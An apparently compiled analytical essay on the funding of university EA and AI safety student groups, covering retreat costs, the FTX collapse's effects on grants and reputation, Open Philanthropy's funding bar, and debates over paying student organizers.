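By August 2023 tlevin no longer endorsed the post. Retreats had turned out to be more costly than expected, and tlevin saw some merit in a former organizer's claim that they could weaken people's judgement. tlevin now thought a group should mainly be a welcoming place on campus to work and talk, partly because that seemed to be why the Harvard AI Safety Team had succeeded. Retreats could still be useful, in tlevin's view, but they should have a specific audience and purpose, and "workshop" was usually a better name.

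The Harvard and MIT AI safety groups held two retreats in autumn 2022 with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations. Several participants at each said they were now significantly more likely to go into AI safety. CAIAC, another student AI safety group, reported that the speakers at the April 2025 workshop were two professors, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research.

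By 2026 these workshops were happening five times per academic year in Essex, Massachusetts, with about 40 participants and ten guests at each. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative wanted to increase this to eight, according to its job advertisement *Workshops and Events Lead*. The job paid $80,000 to $100,000, and half of it was organizing these workshops. At five workshops a year, half the salary comes to about $200 to $250 per participant, not including the venue or food.

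### What retreats cost

The best figures on ordinary retreats come from EA groups. For *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, Farestvedt (2024) studied 15 retreats as an intern at CEA, which had spent a third of its group support budget on retreats in 2023. The median university retreat had 15 attendees and a grant of $2,061. Dividing the median grant by the median attendance gives roughly $137 per person. That excludes anything the participants paid, and 40% of the retreats charged a fee. On average, 60% of the budget went on the venue.

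Farestvedt found that people mostly valued retreats for the friendships they made, and advised organizers to choose a cheaper venue and make it cosy, for example with candles. At least one retreat led to a new AI safety group. But the groups generally ran their feedback surveys on the last day, when people are likely to be most enthusiastic, and 11 of the 15 people Farestvedt interviewed had organized a retreat themselves. Organizers generally said retreats had hurt their academic work.

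Some retreats cost far more. *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* argues that most aren't worth it. It cites a comparison of CEA-supported events in which retreats averaged $1,500 per person, about twice as much as conferences, and seemed to produce similar value per person. A commenter replied that $1,500 seemed very high and that the one retreat they knew about had cost six or seven times less, or roughly $215 to $250. The sample included some very expensive retreats, probably because the movement was spending so freely in 2022.

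The case for retreats depends heavily on the cost per head. If 5% to 10% of attendees change their priorities, as tlevin guessed, each change costs about $1,400 to $2,700 at $137 a head, and $15,000 to $30,000 at $1,500 a head. Either retreat could be a bargain if the change lasts and wouldn't have happened anyway, but a funder who believes that should still prefer the cheaper one.

### Workshops for a $35 ticket

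Students could also go to retreats organized outside their own group. The Global Challenges Project runs three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity for students from many universities. An early *Global Challenges Project* announcement offered a free workshop in Berkeley over Thanksgiving. By 2025 a ticket cost $35, including meals and accommodation, and people who couldn't otherwise afford to come could ask for help with travel. *Apply to attend a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2025!* (LNE, 2024) announced six workshops for that year in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley.

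The ticket price covered very little of the cost. Open Philanthropy gave the project $441,000 in March 2024 and another $496,000 that November. Each workshop typically has 20 to 35 attendees, according to the Global Challenges Project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*. If the November grant paid for exactly the six workshops planned for 2025, they cost about $2,400 to $4,100 per person. The true cost could be lower if the money lasted longer, or higher if there were other funders. It would also include staff and some long flights, which a student group's weekend in a nearby cottage doesn't need.

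When Kairos took over the project, it said a workshop cost about as much per participant as SPAR, its remote research mentorship programme, and that the effect on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. The claim about effect is weak, because it would hold even if a workshop had a tenth of SPAR's effect at the same cost.

Funders published little about safeguards for overnight events. The Global Challenges Project accepted only students aged 18 or over. CEA set a higher bar for retreats than for other expenses, but Farestvedt attributes this to the cost and difficulty of retreats. Open Philanthropy's 2025 description of its group funding has no separate conditions for overnight events, although the application form or grant agreements may have included some.

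### Asking the guests about the bill

In spring 2022, Harvard's EA group ran an anonymous survey asking attendees of its retreat to rate, from 1 to 10, how uncomfortable the spending on it had made them. Among the 18 people who answered, the mean was 3.1, the median was 3 and the most common answer was 1. When the survey asked how to improve the next retreat, nobody suggested spending less, and several people suggested things that would cost more.

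One person answered 9 on the discomfort scale, but also praised the "excellent arrangements", wanted to add daily Covid tests and gave a 9 when asked whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the EA community. They may have read the discomfort scale backwards. A commenter raised this possibility, and the organizer who reported the results thought it quite likely. If the respondent meant 2, the mean falls to about 2.7.

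The people who answered were mostly comfortable with the spending, but they had all chosen to come on an expenses-paid retreat, as the organizer acknowledged, and anyone who found the idea distasteful had probably stayed at home. Only a little over half of the attendees answered. The survey is therefore weak evidence about Rosenfeld's worry, which was partly about students who might have joined if the group had spent less. About 50 people had registered for the retreat and about 32 came. Asking the others why they hadn't come would have been an easy way to start finding out whether the spending put students off.

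## November 2022: the FTX collapse and what was cut

Campus groups lost less money than one might expect when FTX collapsed in November 2022, because the FTX Future Fund had directly funded very little student organizing. It had, however, promised the Centre for Effective Altruism almost $14 million, partly for student groups. The collapse led Open Philanthropy to raise its standard for new grants, and it damaged effective altruism's reputation. ChatGPT came out the same month and made students much more interested in AI, so it is hard to tell how much of what happened next was due to FTX.

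### What the Future Fund paid for on campus

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and by mid-June had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its own progress report. More than 100 people outside the fund had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to give away, and the fund's staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

Nearly all the money went into large grants. The 41 largest totaled $109 million, while the 119 grants of less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million. Even if students had received all of those small grants, their share would have been under 2% of the total.

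These are the grants that come closest to funding student groups or AI safety programmes for students:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CEA | $13.94 million | General support, including conferences, websites and EA student groups |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Nine weeks of summer study in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Building a community of French students and academics interested in AI safety, pandemics and climate change |
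| More than 20 university students | $3,000 to $20,000 each | Summer research and study, mostly on AI safety |
| An individual at Harvard | $30,000 | Six months' salary for supporting students interested in the world's most pressing problems |
| Another individual | $26,000 | Supporting students who wanted careers in such problems |

Only the last two look much like organizer pay. The Harvard salary works out at $60,000 a year, the bottom of the range Open Philanthropy was then offering full-time American organizers who weren't undergraduates. By late July the fund had made well over 200 grants and published 112 of them. None of the published grants went to a university AI safety group by name, but some of the others may have supported such groups.

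Much of the AI safety money also paid for activities that ended before FTX collapsed. ML Safety Scholars ran over the summer, and the small research grants were also for summer work. A student who received $10,000 in June and spent it by September didn't lose a grant in November, but might have had to worry about paying it back.

### Unpaid grants and demands for repayment

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The departing team wrote that it could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

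One of these grants was $158,000 for Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a PhD at Cambridge that October. It was meant to cover tuition of about £27,000 a year and living costs of £18,000, but the money hadn't arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reports that he couldn't find any and left the next day.

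People who had already received their grants might have to return them. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, in this case since 13 August. In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who refused. One student with a grant of more than $150,000 told Howcroft that they were trying to give it back. The student believed that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each.

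The student's estimate of "hundreds" seems high. By June the fund had made only 119 grants of under $50,000, averaging about $17,000, and many went to people who weren't students. The student was guessing from the numbers in online groups, and may have been counting people who got FTX money through other organizations.

The largest repayment affecting student groups came from Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. It paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, which was everything its British and American branches had received from FTX in 2022, according to its December 2023 *EV updates*. So receiving a grant outside the 90-day window did not guarantee that a charity could keep it. CEA's grant made up about half of the repayment, assuming FTX had paid the grant in full.

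This was a serious loss for CEA. It had budgeted about $1.5 million for university groups in 2022, and the grant was worth nine times as much. But the grant was for general support, so it's unclear how much would have reached students. Effective Ventures said the settlement came entirely from FTX's own money and from donors who had agreed to help pay it, so CEA didn't have to repay FTX with other people's donations for student groups. The affair persuaded Effective Ventures to split up, and CEA began the process of becoming a separate charity.

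Most smaller recipients seem to have faced few consequences, though they couldn't have known this in advance. By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted by Open Philanthropy. If that includes Effective Ventures, the others paid back less than $1 million each on average. FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations and concluded that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it recovered. Some people with grants of under $50,000 still got letters demanding the money, which must have been frightening for a student who had already spent it on rent.

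### Open Philanthropy raises the bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days of the collapse it paused most new funding for longtermist work. The pause covered AI, biosecurity and building the EA community, so it affected both kinds of student group. Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments and left its calls for applications open, but it stopped evaluating most of the applications it received. It made exceptions for urgent requests, particularly small ones, which may have helped some organizers.

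The pause ended around the turn of the year, after roughly seven weeks. A student who applied in November for money to run a spring reading group might have worried over the winter, but most of the groups' autumn activities were already paid for.

The higher standard that followed could have mattered much more. Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for it:

- projects that had relied on FTX would now be applying for the same money;
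- Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen, partly because of the price of Meta shares;
- the number of people doing longtermist work was growing, and so was spending on them.

Only the first resulted from FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy had already cut planned spending in mid-2022 because stock markets were falling, although that cut was to global health. Longtermist grants would probably have tightened somewhat even without the collapse.

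To set the new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since an organization's first million dollars may do much more good than its second. Then they divided the list into tiers and considered how much it would cost to fund everything in each tier and those above it.

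On 30 January 2023, Open Philanthropy announced that it would fund any grant in its fourth tier or better, and fifth-tier grants under certain conditions. By dollar value, about 40% of its recent longtermist grantmaking would have ranked in the fourth tier or better, and about 70% in the fifth or better. Its best estimate was that 55% would have been funded under the new policy.

Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, so the 45% figure was not a cut in overall spending. If the total stayed the same, the 45% would go to other projects, including some that had lost their FTX funding. Open Philanthropy had invited these grantees to apply, without promising them special treatment. The higher bar was therefore bad for people with mediocre projects and possibly good for people with excellent ones who had been relying on FTX.

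The calculation behind the budget also suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't short of cash. To use up a fund in n years while earning a real return of r a year, one can spend a fixed share of the original capital each year, equal to

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At a 5% return, a fund meant to last 20 years can spend about 8% a year, and one meant to last 50 years can spend about 5.5%. Open Philanthropy said its longtermist spending could roughly double before the money was on course to run out in 20 years. This implies it was planning to spend about 4% a year, which would let the capital keep growing. It was holding money back because it expected to find more good projects later.

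Some people thought this was the wrong response. One commenter on the November announcement argued that the people, ideas and judgement behind FTX's projects were still there, so an extra dollar should now do more good than usual. Another thought many of the projects probably weren't worth continuing, and suggested three months of funding to help people move on. I find the second view more convincing for projects that only FTX had wanted to fund, because it approved them so quickly. But a good student group whose funder disappears mid-year may lose its organizers before anyone has time to assess it.

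Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could tell how student groups ranked. Some commenters asked it to publish the tiers, or at least to tell grantees where they stood. Others replied that a public list would embarrass organizations and that people would misread it. The rules for fifth-tier grants could have worked against student organizers, because Open Philanthropy wanted those grants to take little time to investigate, and checking a 20-year-old's references takes a lot of staff time per dollar granted.

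At least the leading AI safety groups easily met Open Philanthropy's new standard for funding. Most of the known funding for the Harvard and MIT groups came after Open Philanthropy adopted it.

### What happened to EA's reputation

Bankman-Fried had been the movement's most famous donor, and there is fairly strong evidence that his fall hurt EA as a whole. CEA's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 to early November 2022, then lost an average of 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. New pledges through Giving What We Can, which encourages people to promise part of their income to effective charities, ran about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022.

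Donations departed most sharply from their earlier trend. Since 2017, EA Funds had attracted more donors every month than in the same month a year earlier, but that growth stopped in December 2022. The number of donors rose by 6% between November and December that year, when people tend to give to charity, compared with an average of 36% in the previous five years.

The timing suggests that the FTX collapse put off donors, since it's hard to see what else would have done so that December. But falling markets had also left many donors poorer, and some of the decline in newsletter subscriptions may have come from reduced advertising. The later figures also reflect other scandals in early 2023, including one about sexual misconduct by a prominent member of the movement.

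Rethink Priorities, a research organization within EA, surveyed members of the movement in December 2022, and over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that members' satisfaction with the community fell by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. One commenter pointed out that people who rate a community at 3 out of 10 have usually left it and don't answer its surveys, so the real range of answers is narrow and the drop is bigger than it looks.

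The collapse also made earlier worries about depending on a funder seem more reasonable. In the comments on the resignation letter, someone from Lightcone Infrastructure, which had received $2 million from the Future Fund, said they had warned colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. They said they had heard this from many people, almost all of whom seemed afraid of what he would do if he learned who had said it. The students Lewars spoke to in April had similar fears about funders.

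Another commenter suggested that grantees should publicly state any reservations when they accept a grant. The commenter cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization that had often criticized its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, apparently without losing money for it. An established institute can probably take that risk, but I doubt many second-year students would.

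### Did students notice?

Most students hadn't heard of EA, which limited the damage on campus. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities interviewed students at universities about what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, or 5.6%. (*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* originally gave a higher figure, because it included five people who had mentioned FTX but hadn't encountered EA.)

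CEA surveyed organizers of university EA groups in May 2023 and asked how worried they were about their group's image on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organizers mentioned FTX, and both said they hadn't seen any effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

These results are reassuring, but neither survey was well designed to detect a loss of members. A student can say where they first heard of EA and still think much less of it than they used to. It would have been better to ask directly whether people had any concerns or negative opinions about EA, as a commenter suggested. CEA's survey missed anyone whose group had already shut down. Both surveys also came before Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, when FTX was back in the news.

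A student group needs a few dozen interested people rather than a good reputation with everyone on campus, and those people are the most likely to look up EA and read about FTX. A group may not notice if 5% of the student body comes to dislike EA, but losing two of its five organizers would be a disaster.

One new organizer's experience shows how hard it is to identify the cause, even for someone directly involved. About 200 people visited the group's stall at a clubs fair, and one came only to say that EA lets rich people feel good while doing bad things. Later, another club withdrew from a joint event because its members had concerns about EA. The organizer suspected that FTX was partly responsible, but neither the visitor nor the club had mentioned it.

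### Fewer EA students, more interest in AI safety

Dutch universities provide some of the best evidence of a decline. About 291 people there completed a university group's introductory EA course in 2022, and about 212 did in 2023, a fall of 27%. Dutch organizers also reported far less interest in EA programmes but a lot in AI safety ones. The counts cover only EA courses, so they don't show how many students took up AI safety instead.

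Jeyapragasan's comparison of applications at MIT points the same way.

Damage to EA's reputation explains this pattern better than a general shortage of money. AI safety groups and EA groups had many of the same funders, and Open Philanthropy's pause applied to both. But a student who no longer liked EA because of Bankman-Fried could still join an AI safety club, especially one whose posters didn't mention EA.

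ChatGPT could also explain much of the drop in EA students. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and within months students everywhere were using it. AI safety clubs no longer had to persuade newcomers that AI might become powerful. Some students who would have taken an EA course in 2022 because they were curious about AI could now go straight to an AI safety course, and some organizers switched too. This would have reduced the number of EA students even without the FTX scandal.

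I suspect the FTX collapse did more to reduce interest in EA, and ChatGPT did more to increase interest in AI safety. The numbers of donors and newsletter subscribers began falling too soon for ChatGPT to be a likely cause. But on campus, the two effects overlapped from the start of the spring term. Comparing universities that already had a separate AI safety group with those that didn't would help separate them. If EA courses shrank just as much where students had no AI safety group to join, ChatGPT would be a less likely explanation.

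There were also other causes. In Sydney, for example, fewer students came to campus after the pandemic, which hurt university groups of all kinds.

Donors may have drawn a similar distinction between EA and AI safety. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports the impressions of people raising money for Effective Ventures' projects, who said the biggest change by far was the loss of FTX's own donations. Apart from that, the best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising for EA community building had suffered mildly to moderately. The evidence is anecdotal, but this difference would have given an organizer who cared mainly about AI another reason to run an AI safety group.

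### Did FTX end paid organizing?

Student organizers were still being paid more than two years after FTX collapsed in November 2022. CEA had closed its Campus Specialist programme before the collapse, but Open Philanthropy's organizer fellowship, which had only just begun, went on paying undergraduates until the end of 2024. If the stipends had depended on FTX's money, they would have stopped much sooner.

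The stipend programme also kept running after Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding. A student who got a year's stipend in autumn 2022 would have had to apply again in autumn 2023, well after the change, and many organizers may have failed to get renewed. In July 2025, when Open Philanthropy handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos, it still described the work of student groups as extremely impactful.

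The collapse may still have made stipends smaller or harder to get. The top hourly rate for American undergraduates fell by about a third, as one would expect if the funder had become more careful. But it isn't clear when Open Philanthropy lowered the rate, and over the same period it raised the bottom of the range for full-time organizers, which it probably wouldn't have done if it simply needed to save money.

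The collapse may have mattered more after the stipends ended. In early 2022, an organizer whom Open Philanthropy turned down could try the Future Fund, where any of a hundred people might have recommended a grant. By the end of 2024, the Future Fund no longer existed, and an undergraduate who lost a stipend had far fewer places to ask for money.

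## 2023: press scrutiny and a paid organizer's resignation

In early July 2023, The Washington Post published an article by Nitasha Tiku on how students at Stanford and other elite universities had come to worry about AI wiping out humanity. The article, which was mainly about AI safety groups, reported how much Open Philanthropy was willing to pay student organizers. About a month later, a former president of Columbia University's EA group wrote on the movement's online forum that he had received "an outrageous amount of money" for running it, and that the pay hadn't made him take the job more seriously.

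### The Washington Post article

Tiku's article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, centres on two people at Stanford. Paul Edwards, who helped develop the course on preventing human extinction, had expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He soon found that some were more worried that AI would become as smart as humans and destroy them. Gabriel Mukobi, who had just graduated, had helped start the Stanford AI Alignment group the summer before.

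According to the article, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI, and AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half. Undergraduate leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance, and their groups up to $100,000 a year for expenses. Open Philanthropy's own page put the insurance payment at $14,050, so two digits may have been swapped. Tiku didn't name any student who had received close to the maximum, or say whether Mukobi had been on a stipend.

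The article covers Mukobi's recruiting at much greater length than the pay. A blog post announcing the group compared it to a tree. A broad range of students were the soil, and the most promising ones were the roots, whom the group would "funnel" up the trunk. The group planned to prioritize students and avoid approaching AI professors who didn't share its concerns. Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists, offering free boba tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction, and didn't mention EA or longtermism. By the time of the article, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

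The critics Tiku quoted objected to the donors' priorities more than to the size of the stipends. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's work on AI ethics, said the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". She and others argued that the movement drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Edwards complained that members of the movement commented on each other's work in online forums and revised it in response, a kind of peer review that left out academic experts.

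If students hear about AI risk mainly from donor-funded groups, and read mainly what those groups recommend, they may not come across the best objections. Free books, travel and paid leadership roles give them further reasons to stay. The article shows that these incentives existed but gives little evidence that they changed anyone's mind. Mukobi, for example, at first found it hard to believe that AI could eradicate humanity, then joined Stanford's EA club and watched AI improve rapidly in 2022. Mukobi's views could have changed even if no organizers had been paid.

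### Which criticisms Open Philanthropy answered

Aaron Gertler replied for Open Philanthropy in a comment on Lizka's forum post about the article. He was most convincing on the amounts. He said an organizer who took a gap year to work full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000, but most grants were much smaller. This distinction matters because a reader of the article could easily picture a student earning $80,000 for running a club while taking classes. Gertler also said that nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000, and gave the $7,500 example.

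Gertler said the half-billion figure was roughly right as a total for eight years of spending on AI, if work on EA and existential risk was counted as partly about AI. But under 5% of it had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. That is less than $25 million, or about $3 million a year on average, though annual spending may have grown after the organizer fellowship began in 2022. Even this small share can be a lot of money for student clubs, most of which run on a few hundred dollars.

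Gertler's comment didn't explain why the leaders of a student club needed to be paid. Zabel and Bergal had given their reasons the year before, but Post readers who found the pay strange would have learned only that most organizers were paid less.

The reply was also weaker on whether donors were steering students. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Tiku that present-day harms deserved a robust response, and that both these harms and the more speculative risks stemmed from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intend. Gertler added that people don't regard concern about catastrophic sea-level rise as a distraction from the damage climate change is already doing.

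This argument is reasonable for research, since some of the same safeguards may help with both kinds of harm, but it is weaker for students' time. Someone who spends ten hours a week on an AI safety group has ten fewer hours for a group on surveillance or climate change, and Open Philanthropy's fellowship didn't pay people to lead those. It did fund groups on pandemics and on EA more broadly, so the charge that it steered students towards a single risk is overstated. The programme's purpose was to steer them towards a short list of risks, as Gertler indicated when he hoped that its students would become "tomorrow's researchers, governance experts, and advocates for safer systems".

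Whether that is objectionable depends partly on how serious the risks are. Companies and religious groups also pay to persuade students, and few people think this is wrong in itself. The more specific worry is that paid organizers may be less willing to hear or repeat objections. Open Philanthropy didn't discuss this in its reply to the article.

Members of the EA movement took the article fairly calmly. Nathan Young thought it was "within tolerance" and rather supportive. Jeff Kaufman disagreed. He pointed to phrases such as "dorm-room musings" and to Tiku's description of AI takeover as purely hypothetical, when some of Edwards's concerns were hypothetical too. Rosenfeld had warned in 2022 that one careless funder could lead to a damaging headline about spending. The Post's headline was about elite universities' fixation on an AI apocalypse, though the article mentioned the $80,000 figure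 near the top.

### The president of Columbia's EA group resigns

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* recounts how its writer, whom commenters call Dave, joined Columbia's EA group in his first year, intrigued by a rumour that it was a cult. He loved the introductory course, and three months after getting involved he flew to San Francisco for an EA conference, followed by a retreat for people building longtermist groups. He came home convinced that AI safety should be the top priority, and soon became the group's president.

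Dave gradually decided that he had been "duped". Rereading critics such as Hawking helped persuade him, as did noticing that people made him justify his doubts but never asked why he cared about AI safety. After a year as president, he resigned and stepped away from the movement.

He made three main claims about pay:

- Getting paid hadn't made him take the role more seriously, and he suspected the same was true of other organizers.
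- Most EA organizers came from wealthy families, so the money removed few obstacles.
- If Columbia's student newspaper learned how much he earned, it would surely publish an attack on EA.

Dave didn't say how much that was. He discussed Open Philanthropy's fellowship throughout, so it was probably the source. No commenter said they were replying for Open Philanthropy, but Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, wrote a long response.

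### Did pay buy more organizing?

Other organizers had very different experiences. One commenter had felt guilty about the time they spent organizing and always rushed to finish it. Once funded, they at least doubled their hours and became better at meeting deadlines. McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs at university, and a stipend freed up time for the group. In the last semester McCurdy didn't need the money and stopped taking it. Another commenter, who had left a similar group, thought paying its organizers had benefited only the organizers.

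All of these accounts could be true, because the effect of a stipend depends on what the organizer would have done without it. Suppose someone would organize for H₀ hours a week unpaid and works H₁ hours when paid w dollars an hour. The funder pays for all H₁ hours but gains only the difference, so each extra hour costs

w × H₁ ÷ (H₁ − H₀)

Here is the cost at $25 an hour for four hypothetical organizers who each work ten hours a week when paid:

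| Hours the organizer would work unpaid | Extra hours | Cost per extra hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, because they would need another job | 10 | $25 |
| 5 | 5 | $50 |
| 8 | 2 | $125 |
| 10 | 0 | No extra hours at any price |

The commenter who doubled their hours fits the second row, and Dave seems close to the last. A funder could therefore get more from its budget by picking the right organizers than by cutting everyone's pay by a few dollars. The calculation leaves out quality, though. A student who works the same ten hours but prepares better discussions might still be worth paying.

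Dave was in a good position to know whether pay had changed his own behaviour. His case is a counterexample to Bergal's claim that funding generally leads people to do better work, though a single case doesn't refute it. He had much less basis for judging how seriously other organizers took their roles or how rich their families were. His knowledge of other groups came from talking to organizers at selective American universities, and he acknowledged that it was incomplete. He also admitted that feeling betrayed had made him write more aggressively than he intended. The commenter who praised the stipends may have had the opposite bias, since people who benefit from a grant have a motive to believe it is working.

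CEA saw the organizers' own development as a large part of the benefit. McCurdy later wrote that CEA's programmes had focused on organizers because of evidence that much of the impact came from them rather than from their groups' members. If so, a stipend could be good value even if the group barely improved, as long as the organizer went on to do valuable work, and losing someone like Dave would be a serious loss.

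### Was it strange to pay them?

Dave thought it was weird to be paid for running a college club, because everyone else volunteered. Several commenters agreed. One, from Haverford College in Pennsylvania, knew of only one paid student group there, an environmental committee that worked with university offices and had its own donor. Its leaders earned the normal student wage of $9 to $10 an hour. Others disputed that everyone else volunteered. The organizer who had doubled their hours said that some environmental, religious and computing groups at their university paid students or hired interns. Someone else had brought up PETA, the animal rights organization, which pays students to arrange protests on campus.

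A British commenter thought the PETA comparison missed the point because PETA paid for particular events, whereas an EA organizer was paid for holding a position that students elsewhere held as volunteers. The commenter also wondered whether a student who had accepted a large grant would feel free to refuse to run a conference during final exams. This problem is easy to overlook when a funder describes the money as a grant and says that nobody directs the work.

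At some Australian universities, club members must elect their leaders, so CEA could vet and train an organizer who then lost the election to someone it had never met. The funder would then have to either support the winner or pay an organizer who didn't lead the club.

Dave's prediction was about Columbia's student newspaper, so the Post article didn't test it. But there is some evidence for the underlying worry. A former Columbia student who had become a donor wrote that the pay, together with the group's dedicated space, "basically destroys the club's credibility". The British commenter would also have thought much less of EA if they had learned at a freshers' fair that its organizers were paid. These are only two people, and both were already interested enough to be reading an EA forum.

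The donor mainly worried, as Rosenfeld had, that high pay would attract people who cared about money. Companies have the same problem, but they evaluate their employees and fire the bad ones, which is hard for student clubs to do. Another commenter replied that Columbia's group didn't advertise salaries. Organizers applied individually to an outside funder and had an interview, so a student who only wanted money would first have to get deeply involved and then convince the interviewer. That probably deters such students, but it doesn't deter someone who is moderately interested in EA and exaggerates their interest.

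One student claimed to have faced that temptation. This commenter had helped restart an EA group but left because the others were unwilling to engage with criticism of AI safety. They were "quite certain" they could have got CEA funding by lying that AI safety was their priority, but they weren't willing to. They apparently never applied, so the comment shows what they believed about CEA, not how it made decisions. McCurdy described almost the opposite policy. He said CEA's interviewers raised counterarguments, and that one of the most common reasons for turning a group down was that its organizers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them. Even under that policy, students who believed CEA wanted a particular answer might not apply.

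### Retreats and newcomers' judgement

Dave criticizes retreats in more detail than he criticizes pay, saying they "disable people's epistemic immune system". In his account, a newcomer arrives in an unfamiliar place and doesn't want to stand out by disagreeing with the organizers. For several days, people who know far more about AI safety tell the newcomer confidently how important it is. The newcomer has to trust them, because the retreat is meant for talking to people and leaves no time to look up counterarguments. By the time the newcomer gets home and can check the claims, they already believe most of them, and any objections have to overcome that belief.

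This is a plausible account of what happened to Dave in San Francisco, and another commenter said it matched their own retreat almost disconcertingly well. But Dave also ran a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, and felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take EA seriously. If retreats reliably overwhelmed people's judgement, this one should have converted some of them. The outcomes may have differed because the San Francisco retreat was full of experienced people who agreed with each other, while everyone who came to Dave's was new.

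A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, said its workshops also deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people open to changing their minds. Many staff were convinced that catastrophic risks were extremely important, but in this commenter's experience they taught only ways of thinking and never used the workshops to promote AI safety. The commenter was alarmed to hear that student retreats were using similar conditions to promote particular conclusions.

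McCurdy accepted that retreats were risky, and apologized to Dave, who had attended one of CEA's own events. But McCurdy rejected the claim that retreats worked mainly by weakening people's defences. Like tlevin in 2022, McCurdy valued the time retreats gave students to think about changing their plans. McCurdy had found the first few intense and alienating but still valuable, partly because McCurdy could go back to friends outside EA who would push against the ideas. A sensible precaution, then, would be for organizers to encourage newcomers, before they change their plans, to discuss what they heard with people who weren't there.

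Dave thought his group favoured AI safety in other ways besides retreats. At the end of one introductory course, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the first two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. One commenter rightly replied that two out of five is hardly groupthink. Dave's choice of whom to encourage is better evidence that the group favoured AI safety. If organizers keep encouraging only the people who choose AI safety, an EA group will come to consist mostly of such people, even if its course doesn't change anyone's mind. Dave suspected that he was overestimating how much course leaders persuaded people, and that those who became deeply involved had mostly held similar views from the start.

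This part of the complaint applies less to AI safety groups. An EA group claims to help people work out for themselves how to do the most good, so it misleads them if it quietly pushes them towards one answer. A student who joins an AI safety group already knows what it is about. One of the most prominent replies to Dave argued for roughly this reason that AI safety should have its own movement. Others feared that separating the two would leave AI safety groups with even less disagreement, because their members would no longer spend time with people who had chosen other causes. Retreats could affect newcomers' judgement in either kind of group.

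Some EA groups worked differently from Columbia's. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada ran no introductory course, paid nobody and helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. The organizer suggested that "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a more accurate title for Dave's post.

### Need-based pay, or $15 an hour

Dave wanted Open Philanthropy to limit stipends to organizers who needed them. Failing that, he thought it should base stipends on the results of its exit survey of organizers. If the survey showed that funding had helped somewhat, he thought Open Philanthropy should cut the rate to around $15 an hour, a number he admitted to making up. If funding had helped little or not at all, he thought the stipends should end.

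Need-based pay would direct money towards organizers in the top row of the table, who would otherwise have to take another job. McCurdy was sympathetic but said need was hard to track. CEA had instead made its own, smaller stipend programme opt-in. An opt-in programme is cheap to run and doesn't require students to disclose their parents' income, but it relies on richer students choosing not to ask. CEA also held back part of each stipend until the end of the semester, when it could check that the organizer had done the work. It was considering ending stipends altogether.

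Some commenters thought stipends should not depend on financial need. The organizer who had doubled their hours argued that anyone who works diligently should be paid for it, though they accepted that somewhat lower pay would probably work just as well. The disagreement is about what a stipend is. Paying two people differently for the same work because of their parents seems unfair if a stipend is a wage, but if it is a way to get more organizing done, paying someone who would have done the work anyway is a waste.

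A flat $15 an hour would be much simpler. Someone organizing for ten hours a week over a 30-week year would get $4,500, compared with $6,750 to $12,000 at Open Philanthropy's early rates for American undergraduates. The job would attract fewer people who only wanted money, because it would pay about as much as other campus work. But the money would still go to volunteers who didn't need it, and the change might do little for appearances, because a lower rate won't reassure people who object to paying club presidents at all.

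### The quarrel over the EA Infrastructure Fund

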